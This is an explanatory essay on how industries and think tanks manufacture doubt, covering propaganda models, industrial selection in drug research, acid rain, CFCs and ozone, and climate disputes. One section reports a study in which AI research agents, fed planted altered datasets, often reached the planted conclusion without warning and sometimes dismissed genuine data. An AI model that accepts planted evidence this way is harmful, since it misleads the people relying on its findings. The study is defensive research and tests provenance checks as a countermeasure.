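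Few real readers know exactly how a propagandist selects evidence. Some propagandists are also respected scientists, so readers may not suspect any selection at all. General distrust of sources is a poor substitute for that knowledge, since Weatherall and O'Connor found in other work that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable evidence leave a community permanently polarised. A campaign can be worthwhile even when its audience is sophisticated. In Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's model, a company can gain by creating a think tank even though the official considers whether witnesses are credible. The company prefers a think tank that sometimes takes extreme positions to one that is reliably moderate.

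Policymakers can more easily check for repeated studies. In the basic model, a policymaker may count a misleading study twice, once when the scientist who ran it reports it and again when the propagandist forwards it. Without this double counting, the share of scientists a policymaker must hear from falls from 24 to 19 per cent in the easier case above, and from 79 to 44 per cent in the harder one.

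Selective sharing would not mislead readers who saw every study, but outsiders usually see only the published ones. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, discuss a paper by Facebook employees that reported less hate speech after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, so an outsider cannot tell whether the bans were the company's first attempt or the first one that appeared to work.

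### Paying honest scientists whose methods help

Even a complete set of studies can mislead if the sponsor has influenced which scientists do most of the research. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who proposed that such drugs might prevent heart attacks, warned that they could also make the irregularity worse. His group judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks.

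Companies that made drugs for irregular heartbeats funded researchers like Joel Morganroth, who tested whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. This was quicker to measure than whether patients lived longer. The companies also arranged for him to chair a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate the drugs. When another researcher, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. During the 1980s the quicker measure became standard, even among scientists without industry money. In 1989, researchers running a randomised trial reported that the drugs substantially increased deaths. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

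Morganroth's views had not changed when the companies began to pay him, and many industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner simulated this process, which they call industrial selection, with 20 scientists comparing a harmful drug with no treatment. The scientists used different methods, so some of them honestly measured the drug as better than it was. A company funded those scientists, who could then run more trials. They also trained more of the newcomers, who adopted their methods. Even modest funding made the community less likely to reach the right conclusion, though the money did not bias any scientist's judgement. When all the scientists used the same method, the company had no basis for choosing among them, and the effect disappeared.

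Public funding did not automatically correct this. An agency that rewarded the most productive scientists often funded people who were productive because the company had already funded them. The community did much better when the agency ignored industry-funded work in judging applicants.

In this simulation the company knows every scientist's bias in advance, which is unrealistic. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) had the company learn from results which scientists were worth funding, and it still shifted the consensus. They doubt that an agency could reliably identify industry-funded work, because scientists' disclosures are so incomplete. In their simulations, awarding some grants at random counteracted the bias.

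Reviews of many medical trials find that industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do, yet score at least as well on standard quality checks. Industrial selection may also help explain this. Other explanations include comparing a new drug with an unsuitable dose of an old one, or leaving bad results unpublished.

Sponsors can also choose the question. Coca-Cola funded and publicised research on exercise and obesity, much as tobacco companies had supported work on other causes of lung disease. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) explain why such research, even when accurate, can mislead a perfectly rational reader. Someone who is sneezing may suspect a cold, but less so after learning that the pollen count is high. In the same way, good evidence that inactivity causes obesity can reduce the blame people assign to sugary drinks, even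 without new evidence about the drinks.

### How much reassurance an industry will buy

An industry also has to decide how much doubt is worth paying for. In Bramoullé and Orset's model, citizens mistake industry reports for independent experiments, and each report costs the industry a fixed amount. In their main numerical example, the industry does best by keeping the public's estimate of the chance of harm at 30 per cent. This takes one or two reports when scientists think harm is 50 per cent likely, and about seven when they think it is 97 per cent likely. Above 97 per cent, the industry buys no reports, and the public's estimate jumps to match the scientists'.

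The industry stops paying for reports so suddenly because the first few barely change the minds of readers who are nearly certain. A report that halves the odds on a 99 per cent belief lowers it only to 98 per cent. The industry would have to pay for several reports like this before it reached the ones that made a difference.

In Bramoullé and Orset's model, more precise experiments help the industry, because people mistake its reports for these experiments and so find the reports more persuasive too. In the network model, better studies hinder the propagandist, who has to find a real study that reached the wrong result, whereas the industry can always buy a reassuring report at the same price. Better research is therefore a stronger defence against selective sharing than against reports written to order.

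The two economists also ask who should pay for public research. A government that follows public opinion may fund too little of it, or fund it because uncertain findings give the industry more room to reassure people. An independent agency does better. If harm looks likely at the start, it funds far more research than would otherwise be worthwhile, to leave the industry little uncertainty to exploit. In the example, when scientists start 90 per cent sure of harm, society gets about 53 per cent of the best achievable welfare with an independent agency and about 10 per cent without one. These percentages depend heavily on the assumed costs and benefits.

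### AI research agents

Some readers are now AI research agents, programs that search for data, analyse them and write up conclusions with little human help. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested whether planted evidence could steer these agents. The test used altered datasets, so it involved fraud rather than selective sharing. But much like the policymakers in the models, the agents had to weigh evidence without knowing who had supplied it or why.

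The team ran agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 450 times on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and kept the altered data off the public internet. In about half the runs, the agents reached the planted conclusion and gave no warning about it. They flagged the manipulation in only 6 per cent. Some agents also found the genuine dataset, but criticised it and accepted the altered one.

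In a second set of runs, the researchers told some agents to behave like rigorous, sceptical scientists, and about 17 per cent of those runs still ended with the planted conclusion. They had other agents also check where each dataset came from, whether it agreed with related data and whether its numbers looked plausible. None of those runs ended with the planted conclusion, although 40 per cent still used the altered data in some way. Gyevnár and colleagues had not observed anyone using the method outside their experiment.

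## Contesting official findings on acid rain and ozone

An official assessment that covers all the studies should protect readers from selective sharing, unless someone influences its summary. In the American dispute over acid rain, one such summary from 1984 led to a long argument about the physicist William Nierenberg's conduct.

### What Likens and his colleagues had shown

Coal and many metal ores contain sulphur, which power plants and smelters release as sulphur dioxide. Furnaces and engines also produce nitrogen oxides. In the air these gases turn into sulphuric and nitric acid, which fall in rain and snow or settle as dry particles, often hundreds of kilometres from the chimney. Each one-unit drop in pH means ten times as much acidity. Clean rain has a pH of about 5.6. Rain at pH 4.1, which was common in the northeastern United States in the 1970s, is about thirty times as acidic.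 Limestone soils neutralise the acid, but in thin soils over granite it washes out the calcium that trees need and releases aluminium, which damages the gills of fish.

The ecologists Gene Likens and Herbert Bormann began testing rain in 1963 at Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire far from heavy industry. They found it many times more acidic than clean rain. They also measured what entered the valley in rain and what left it in streams, so they could work out what the acid was removing from the soil. In 1974 they argued in the journal *Science* that acid rain was a serious problem for the whole region.

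Likens also concluded that rain in the eastern United States had grown more acidic since the mid-1950s, a conclusion that was easier to criticise. In 1982 Gary Stensland and Richard Semonin of the Illinois State Water Survey replied that drought in the 1950s had filled the air with alkaline dust, which neutralised some of the acid in the early samples. This was a fair objection and made the trend less certain, but it did not affect the measurements from the 1970s or the evidence about where the sulphur came from.

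Outside the journals, readers who heard that experts were disputing Likens's work could not easily tell whether the experts disputed the trend or the cause. In May 1984, for example, the business magazine *Fortune* ran an article by William Brown of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, headlined "Maybe Acid Rain Isn't the Villain".

### The White House panel

In 1980 the United States and Canada agreed to study acid rain together. Pollution crossed the border in both directions, but most of it came from the United States, so the United States would have to pay for most of the cleanup. In their version of the joint findings, the Americans did not accept that cause and effect had been established, because nobody had measured how much each factor contributed. Independent reviewers in both countries still saw a need for action.

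The White House science office, under the physicist George Keyworth, commissioned its own review in 1982. Nierenberg, who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the panel. According to the LitCharts study guide to Oreskes and Conway's *Merchants of Doubt*, he chose Likens and the ozone chemist Sherwood Rowland as members. Fred Singer was the only member whom the White House picked directly. Nierenberg's choice of Likens and Rowland suggests that he was not seeking a panel that would dismiss acid rain.

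In its interim statement of June 1983, the panel recommended that the country begin cost-effective cuts in emissions even though scientists did not fully understand the problem. It thus considered and rejected the demand for a higher standard of proof, warning that the damage might become irreversible if the government waited for definitive knowledge.

The full report came out in August 1984. In May a House subcommittee had voted 10 to 9 against an acid rain bill, and some legislators accused the White House of holding the report back. A stronger or earlier report might have changed one vote, though nobody can show that it would have.

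Oreskes and Conway say that the White House science office had the executive summary changed after the panel had finished it, and that Nierenberg went along with this without the other members' knowledge. They also say that the published report included an appendix by Singer that the panel had not approved. *1985 Science Letter On a "Nuclear Winter", S. Fred Singer*, a web page that draws on their book, says that the changes to the summary were a response to questions from Keyworth and made the report much milder in tone.

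In the main text, the panel called acid rain a serious problem and said the government should take steps to reduce emissions. Singer disagreed in his appendix, writing that there was not yet enough data to justify government action. The panel's recommendation therefore survived, and the alleged interference concerned how urgent the problem sounded and how prominently the dissent appeared.

Such changes can still matter to an official who is close to acting, and an opponent of a rule could now cite a White House report to argue for waiting. Some of what happened has innocent explanations, since government offices routinely comment on reports they commission, and panels often print a member's dissent under that member's name. But a summary presents the views of the whole panel, so the members should have seen any substantive change before publication. If Oreskes and Conway's account is right,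 Nierenberg failed in his duty to show them the changes, whatever his motive.

### The defence of Nierenberg

A related dispute concerns a climate report that Nierenberg oversaw for the National Academy of Sciences in 1983. In a 2008 paper, Oreskes, Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that he rewrote the report's summary and conclusions to play down the concerns of the physical scientists on his committee and emphasise the views of its economists. Nierenberg had died in 2000, but his children and son-in-law went through his papers and the committee's records and rejected the charge in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010). The family connection is a reason to examine their evidence carefully, but much of it consists of dates and documents that anyone can check.

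The 2008 paper suggested that Nierenberg's work on President Reagan's transition team helped make him chairman. But the academy's climate board asked him to lead its carbon dioxide work in 1979 and formally appointed him in September 1980, two months before Reagan won the election. It was also not his idea to involve economists, since Congress had asked for a study of economic and social effects, and the economist Thomas Schelling had just led a panel on the same subject. That panel, which included the oceanographer Roger Revelle, wrote: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

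Two quotations in the 2008 paper also look different in context. Nierenberg had written that the effect of carbon dioxide was "not particularly different" from other changes, but he was discussing how hard it is to forecast climate, not how much harm warming would do. According to the minutes of a 1980 meeting, Nierenberg himself said that most oceanographers disagreed with a speculative theory about ocean circulation. Oreskes and her colleagues had attributed the remark to the rest of the committee, as a rebuke to him.

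Nierenberg and colleagues are also persuasive about the scientific opinion of the time. By 1980 specialists were coming to agree that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but they did not agree on what governments should do about it. A 1979 report by JASON, a panel of scientists who advised the US government and whose members included William Nierenberg, predicted 2 to 3 degrees of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide but still advised against far-reaching action. The better-known Charney report of the same year did not assess the social consequences. The 1983 committee's call for more research instead of changes in energy policy was a common position.

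The records are less informative about whether the committee's members were content with the report. Nierenberg's defenders found no sign in the minutes that the members had trouble agreeing. But many of the minutes are drafts that record what was done at a meeting, and would not necessarily include private unease. *Climate Science 1* (2013), a blog post of extracts from Oreskes's work, quotes the physicist Edward Frieman, a JASON colleague of Nierenberg's, as saying of the climate report, "We knew it was garbage, so we just ignored it." Frieman said this in 2007, long after the events, so it is weak evidence about what was in the report. But it suggests that some scientists who disliked the report may have kept quiet, which would explain why the written record shows so little disagreement.

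The documents therefore correct several details in the case against Nierenberg over climate, and they make it hard to maintain that he defied a scientific consensus in favour of action. They do not settle how fairly the summary represented each specialist's chapter. They also cannot clear him over acid rain, where the charge is more specific because it concerns changes to a text after the panel had approved it. Oreskes and Conway, writing in the Los Angeles Times, treat both reports as part of one effort to weaken official conclusions, but the two should be judged separately because the evidence for the acid rain charge is better.

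### What the 1990 law cost

In 1987, an interim report from the federal government's ten-year research programme on acid rain caused another dispute. The programme's director, Lawrence Kulp, presented the damage as limited. Critics objected that the report counted a lake as acidic only below pH 5, although some fish and other animals suffer at around pH 6. Kulp's choice of threshold made the number of affected lakes look small, though he had not misreported any measurement. He left the programme soon afterwards.

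In 1990 Congress passed a law requiring cuts in sulphur dioxide emissions of 10 million tons a year from the 1980 level, mostly from power plants. Each plant received permits to emit a certain amount and could sell any it did not need, so companies that could cut emissions cheaply had a reason to cut more.

Before the law passed, most government and industry forecasts of its annual cost once fully in effect ranged from about $2 billion to more than $7 billion. Economists who later studied what the plants had done estimated the cost at roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a year. Some forecasters had expected a permit to emit one ton to sell for $1,000 or more, but permits sold for less than $200 for most of the 1990s.

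The power companies had reason to exaggerate, but the government's forecasts were also too high, so the error doesn't prove bad faith. Much of the saving had little to do with the law. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1980, and competition between them made it cheap to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to power plants in the Midwest. Equipment for removing sulphur from smoke also improved. Trading helped because it let companies choose the cheapest method.

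The benefits were also a surprise. Most of their estimated value, tens of billions of dollars a year, came from preventing early deaths, because sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people inhale. In the early 1980s the argument had mostly been about lakes and forests, which recovered slowly, partly because the soil had lost so much calcium, as Likens and his colleagues reported in 1996. Singer was therefore right that nobody could yet put a reliable value on the benefits. But they turned out to be much larger than either side had argued, so the years of waiting did considerable harm.

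### How chlorine destroys ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the gases in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. Manufacturers liked them because they are not toxic or flammable and react with almost nothing. Because they are so unreactive, CFCs last long enough in the lower atmosphere to drift up into the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres above most of the Earth. The ozone there absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops.

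In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms (Cl) off the CFCs. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), then gives it up to a free oxygen atom (O):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The ozone has become ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine atom can react again. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound, so a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air can do a great deal of damage.

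In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. They estimated that CFCs would remain in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. Early calculations suggested that if production stayed at its 1972 level, the ozone layer would eventually lose roughly 7 to 13 per cent of its ozone. When they published, nobody had measured any loss or detected the products of the reaction in the stratosphere, so the case for regulation rested on laboratory chemistry and a forecast.

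### The producers' campaign

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told Congress in late 1974 that it would stop making them if credible scientific data showed that they threatened health. The company's chairman, Irving Shapiro, repeated the pledge in newspaper advertisements in 1975. The pledge sounded responsible and required nothing of DuPont at the time, because the company would decide which data were credible.

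Waiting for evidence of harm was risky because the gas was so long-lived. If a gas has an average lifetime of *T* years, the share still in the air *t* years after the last release is *e* to the power −*t*/*T*. For CFC-12, a common refrigerant, *T* is about 100 years, so about 61 per cent would remain fifty years after releases stopped. Once ozone loss was measurable, decades of further loss would be unavoidable. Rowland asked what use it was to develop a science that could make predictions if people were only willing to wait for them to come true.

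Other parts of the industry were more aggressive. Makers of spray cans sponsored a 1975 American tour by Richard Scorer, a British scientist who dismissed the theory that CFCs destroy ozone as a scare story. Industry representatives also pointed to natural sources of chlorine, especially volcanoes. But the CFC producers, unlike the cigarette companies, paid for research that could have proved them wrong. Starting in 1978, their trade association supported a network of stations that measured how long CFCs stay in the atmosphere and confirmed that they last for decades.

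Many consumers stopped buying CFC sprays without waiting for the evidence, and some manufacturers switched to other gases, which were often cheaper. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1980, CFC producers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight limits on the remaining uses, such as refrigeration.

Falling estimates of ozone loss helped companies that disputed the danger. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16 per cent of ozone would eventually be lost. It lowered the estimate to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982, and to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984, because chemists had remeasured the rates of several reactions. A company could quote these figures accurately to argue that the danger was fading. By then DuPont had stopped most of its research on CFC substitutes. None of the models behind the estimates predicted the large springtime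 loss of ozone over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985.

### Think tanks and the 1995 hearing

CFC producers had largely dropped their opposition by 1988. Most later attacks came from people who did not sell CFCs, and by then the evidence was far stronger. Singer wrote sceptical articles in *The Wall Street Journal* and *National Review*. In the 1990s Nierenberg and the other founders of the George C. Marshall Institute tried to blame volcanoes for the Antarctic ozone hole, as Oreskes and Conway wrote in the *Los Angeles Times*.

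Dixy Lee Ray, a zoologist and former governor of Washington state, wrote in a 1990 book that the 1976 eruption of Mount Augustine in Alaska had put 289 billion kilograms of hydrogen chloride into the stratosphere. That would be 570 times the chlorine in a year's world production of CFCs. The figure came from a 1980 paper in *Science*, where it referred to a giant eruption in California about 700,000 years ago. The paper put the amount from Mount Augustine at no more than 175 million kilograms, so Ray's figure was more than 1,600 times too high. The radio host Rush Limbaugh took up the volcano argument and broadcast it to millions of listeners.

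Even the correct figure probably overestimated how much volcanic hydrogen chloride stayed in the stratosphere. Unlike CFCs, hydrogen chloride dissolves easily in water, so rain and ice remove most of it from a volcanic plume on the way up. Scientists also found hydrogen fluoride building up in the stratosphere in step with the release of CFCs, and volcanoes could not explain that buildup.

In September 1995 a House subcommittee under Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, held a hearing called "Stratospheric Ozone: Myths and Realities". Singer testified that there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion. Robert Watson, who had led several international assessments, and Daniel Albritton of the government's atmospheric research agency defended the findings. Representatives John Doolittle and Tom DeLay wanted to delay or repeal the American phase-out of CFCs. When a colleague asked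 Doolittle for peer-reviewed support, he said he would not get involved in such "mumbo-jumbo".

The format gave Singer the same standing as the leaders of assessments by hundreds of specialists. Three weeks later, Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, another pioneer of ozone research. DeLay called the award the "Nobel Appeasement Prize". Congress did not repeal the phase-out, and nearly all American CFC production ended on schedule at the start of 1996.

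### What happened to Rowland

In the 1970s, *Aerosol Age*, a trade magazine for the spray-can industry, suggested without offering evidence that Rowland might be a KGB agent working to destroy capitalism. Other opponents called him a publicity seeker because he had held a press conference and publicly asked for a ban.

Rowland later recalled that for about ten years chemistry departments hardly ever invited him to speak, and that industry groups stayed away too. The insults may have contributed, but so may the close ties between chemistry departments and chemical companies. Some senior scientists also believed that campaigning for any policy damaged the authority of science. Those who sincerely held this view could still have helped to isolate Rowland, who turned out to be right.

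Rowland kept his post at Irvine and continued to publish. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1978, and he later became president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. But he was already an established professor in 1974, and a younger chemist without a permanent job might not have been able to sustain a career through ten years without the usual invitations.

### Why the campaign did not stop regulation

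In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third. Their finding of an ozone hole, as people soon called it, answered the complaint that nobody had observed any damage. The public could also see satellite pictures of ozone loss, which had previously been only a forecast.

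At first scientists could not say what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The explanation depended on the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, when a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps air over the continent and thin clouds form in the stratosphere. On the cloud particles, stable chlorine compounds change into forms that release chlorine when the sun returns in spring. Aircraft measurements in September 1987 found high levels of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, where ozone was disappearing. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol that same month, before they had these results, and its negotiators had deliberately based their case on the global forecasts. The measurements mattered more for the later phase-outs. The hole probably also helped bring about the 1987 agreement by making delay look reckless.

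Substitutes may have mattered more in getting the treaty signed. CFCs had already proved easy to replace in spray cans. In 1986 DuPont said it could supply new refrigerants within about five years if regulation created a market for them. This statement weakened the argument about cost, which usually outlasts doubt about the science. It also suggests that the earlier lack of substitutes was partly a business decision, since companies had no reason to develop expensive chemicals while the old ones were legal.

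Only five companies made CFCs in the United States, and fewer than two dozen made most of the world's supply, so governments could negotiate with nearly all of them. The small number cannot explain the outcome alone, because the American cigarette industry was just as concentrated. But tobacco companies depended almost entirely on cigarettes, while CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so DuPont could stop making them and remain a chemical company.

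DuPont changed its position in steps. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits. American producers feared that Congress or a court would otherwise impose rules on them alone, and a treaty would bind their European competitors as well. Even so, on 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators who had reminded him of the company's old pledge that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in production. On 15 March a large scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

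The timing is good evidence that the science persuaded DuPont, at least in the final step. The decision was easier because DuPont was well placed to profit from selling the replacements. The reversal resembles the abrupt stop in Bramoullé and Orset's model, since by 1988 scientists were more certain and lax regulation was worth less to DuPont. The contrarians who carried on had no sales to consider, but they no longer had a major producer's support, and the treaty was in force by the time of the 1995 hearing.

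### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The most recent full scientific assessment, published in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports these dates, which depend on current policies remaining in place. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the US atmospheric agency that helps to produce the assessments.

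A single year's ozone hole can suggest that the ozone layer is recovering or that it is getting worse. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. At its worst, the ozone deficit was more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average peak-season area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026) blamed an unusually strong polar vortex, and estimated that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. Quoting only the 2026 area could make the treaty look like a failure, even though the figure is accurate.

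The recovery also faces real threats. The treaty still allows factories to use some ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, and some of these chemicals leak into the air. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising leaks and spacecraft debris could together delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

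## Climate: industry coalitions, think tanks and the accusations against IPCC authors

The Montreal Protocol gave companies that produced or burned coal and oil a reason to worry, because it showed that governments would impose binding cuts on a group of gases. In the summer of 1988, the NASA climatologist James Hansen told Congress that human activity was already warming the planet. Unlike DuPont, which could do without CFCs, a coal company had little to sell besides coal. In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers, an American trade association, set up the Global Climate Coalition to oppose mandatory cuts in carbon emissions. According to Brulle's history of the coalition, *Advocating inaction* (2022), Hansen's testimony and the ozone treaty both contributed to the decision.

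### The Global Climate Coalition

The coalition began with 16 organisations and had 79 by June 1991. Electric utilities, coal and steel companies and railways made up about 45 per cent of its members on average. Oil and gas companies were a smaller group, but their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, represented all the large ones. The coalition gave Congress lists of its members, so it was not a front group. It recorded spending $8.3 million between 1994 and 2001, which did not make it especially rich. The tobacco companies' research council had spent more than that on its lawyers' special projects.

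In its early testimony to Congress, the coalition argued that the science was too uncertain to act on, that emissions cuts would damage the economy, and that developing countries had to take part too. The arguments about cost and fairness were ordinary lobbying, but the argument about uncertainty became harder to defend as scientists found more.

The coalition relied on contrarians to make that argument. In 1992 it held a press conference the day before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose volunteer authors assess climate research, was to present new findings. Fred Singer and the climatologist Patrick Michaels told reporters there was "essentially no scientific evidence for global warming". The next year the coalition hired the public relations firm of E. Bruce Harrison, who had organised the attack on *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides.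 The firm planned to recruit outside experts who would seem independent. Brulle concludes that the coalition paid some such spokespeople, but could not establish whether it paid the contrarian scientists. The closest evidence is an application in which Singer asked for money.

In December 1995 the coalition's scientists advised it in an internal memorandum that nearly all the contrarians' scientific arguments were false, but the coalition went on promoting those arguments. By Brulle's account, the scientists also treated human-caused warming as an established fact. The memorandum is stronger evidence than most of the tobacco papers because the scientists were assessing the same arguments that their employer was promoting.

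### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon had been making its own global warming projections since the 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, compared the temperature projections of Exxon's scientists with what later happened. It used more than 100 internal documents and journal articles dating from 1977 to 2014, Fortune (2023) reported.

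They graded each projection with a skill score. In its simplest form, the score is 1 − |*f* − *o*| / *o*, where *f* is the forecast rate of warming and *o* is the observed rate. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and a forecast of no warming scores zero. A forecast of 0.25 degrees a decade would score 75 per cent if the observed rate were 0.20.

A forecast can also go wrong because people burn more or less fuel than the forecaster assumed, even if the forecaster understands the climate. After correcting for this, Supran and colleagues gave Exxon's projections an average score of 75 per cent, give or take 5. Seven scored 85 per cent or more, and one from 1985 scored 99 per cent. Hansen's 1988 projections scored between 28 and 81 per cent on the same basis. Exxon's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted roughly when researchers would first be able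 to detect human-caused warming.

These scores depend on hindsight, since a manager who read the 1985 projection could not have known that it would turn out almost exactly right. With enough projections, one is likely to be very close, so the average is more informative. Supran and colleagues found that Exxon's projections were on average at least as skilful as those of independent scientists, so the company had no private grounds for thinking those scientists were exaggerating.

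Exxon's scientists also published much of their work in journals, so the complaint against the company differs a little from the one against R.J. Reynolds, which kept much of its data on smoke out of print. In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses Exxon of publicly exaggerating the uncertainties and disparaging climate models while its own models were working well. ExxonMobil maintains that its critics' accusations are false. The projections show what its scientists expected, but a court would still need evidence of what the executives who made the public statements had read and believed.

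### Think tanks and their targets

Think tanks could keep disputing climate science without a product to defend. The founders of the George C. Marshall Institute, who blamed volcanoes for the ozone hole, also tried to blame the sun for global warming. Oreskes and Conway, writing in the Los Angeles Times, list the Cato Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Heartland Institute among the larger institutes that took up the cause. Another, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, organised the Cooler Heads Coalition to challenge what it called the myths of global warming.

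For many years researchers described this output by reading samples of it. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, used a language model to classify far more text than anyone could read. They grouped contrarian claims under five headings: warming is not happening, people are not causing it, it will do little harm, the proposed remedies will not work, and climate science and its supporters are unreliable. They trained the model on hand-labelled paragraphs, then ran it on two decades of material from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs.

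The think tanks and blogs mainly attacked the integrity of climate science and scientists. Coan and colleagues found that, over time, the attacks increasingly targeted climate policy and renewable energy as well. An institute that wants to prevent a carbon tax has little need to explain the temperature record if it can persuade readers that the people who compiled it are dishonest. It can also accept that the climate is warming and argue that the tax is a bad idea.

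The classification measures how often writers made a claim, not whether they were honest or how many people read them. It also includes legitimate arguments alongside false ones. Someone who calls a particular subsidy wasteful may well be right, so most such claims are not useful evidence of manufactured doubt. The attacks on scientists are more relevant, and the best-known of them began two years before the period the study covers.

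### Drafting chapter 8

The IPCC's second assessment, completed at the end of 1995, had three parts, and the part on physical science had eleven chapters. A team of lead authors drafts each chapter from published research and revises it after other experts and governments comment. Delegates from the member governments then meet to approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. They only "accept" the chapters, which run to hundreds of pages. This means they trust that the authors have given a balanced account and dealt properly with the comments.

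Chapter 8 was about whether the world was warming beyond its natural variations and whether people were responsible. Its convening lead author was Benjamin Santer, an American climate scientist who specialised in statistical tests of climate models. Until then, models that included only carbon dioxide had not matched the observations. They implied that the planet should have warmed by about 1 degree over the century, twice the actual warming, and they put too much of the warming in the northern hemisphere. Michaels and other critics had correctly pointed this out.

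The new work that Santer and others brought to the chapter added sulphate particles to the climate models. These particles come from burning coal and oil, and they cool the air beneath them, mostly in the industrial north. When the models included both greenhouse gases and sulphates, their pattern of warming matched the measurements much more closely, and the match improved over time. The researchers were looking for a "fingerprint", a pattern that would distinguish one cause of warming from another. A brighter sun would have warmed the stratosphere along with the air below it, while greenhouse gases warm the lower air and cool the stratosphere. The stratosphere was cooling, though the loss of ozone explained part of that.

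Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, put the chance that the pattern match was a coincidence at roughly 10 per cent, if nothing else were known. The match, the physics and records of past climates together persuaded most specialists that a human influence was more likely than not. In the summary for policymakers, these specialists and the governments agreed to say that the balance of evidence "suggests that there is a discernible human influence on global climate". The rest of that paragraph was almost entirely caveats.

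About seventy climate scientists argued over the chapter for hours at a meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, in July 1995. Governments took it up in Madrid in late November. Saudi Arabia led the objections, and the delegate from Kenya proposed dropping the chapter. The chairman sent the objectors to work on the wording with the authors. No Saudi delegate attended that session, but the Kenyan delegate, a trained scientist, sat through about half of it and then told the full meeting that he now supported the chapter.

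This account comes from the climatologist Stephen Schneider, a participant on Santer's side who sat next to the Kenyan in that room. He also recalled that Saudi delegates often objected in the full meeting soon after getting notes from the Global Climate Coalition's representative.

### The charge of "scientific cleansing"

In early December, Santer revised the chapter in consultation with his co-authors. John Houghton, the co-chairman of the working group, had authorised the changes. Santer revised the wording because reviewers, including some at Madrid, had asked for it to be clearer. He also removed the concluding summary because none of the other ten chapters had both an opening and a concluding summary.

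The printed report came out in May 1996, and the coalition soon sent reporters and politicians a nine-page analysis in which it compared the published chapter with the draft of October 1995. The Global Climate Coalition's *The IPCC* (1996) accused the IPCC in its full title of "institutionalized 'scientific cleansing'", at a time when the war in Bosnia had made "ethnic cleansing" a familiar phrase. These were its main examples:

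| Question | Draft of October 1995 | Published chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Has any study traced the warming to people? | "no study to date has positively attributed all or part of that change" to human causes | The authors removed this sentence and wrote in the opening summary of increasing confidence in a human effect |
| When will scientists identify a human effect? | The best answer is "We do not know" | The authors removed this answer |
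| Is attribution unambiguous? | Few if any would say so, or expect it in the next "several years" | Few would call it "completely unambiguous", or expect that in the next "few years" |
| How large is the human effect? | No study has measured it | Pattern studies have still not measured it, but it may not be negligible |

The published chapter was clearly more confident than the draft, but the coalition's own quotations show that the authors kept important caveats, including the admission that nobody had measured the size of the human effect on climate. Readers could still tell that the question was not fully settled.

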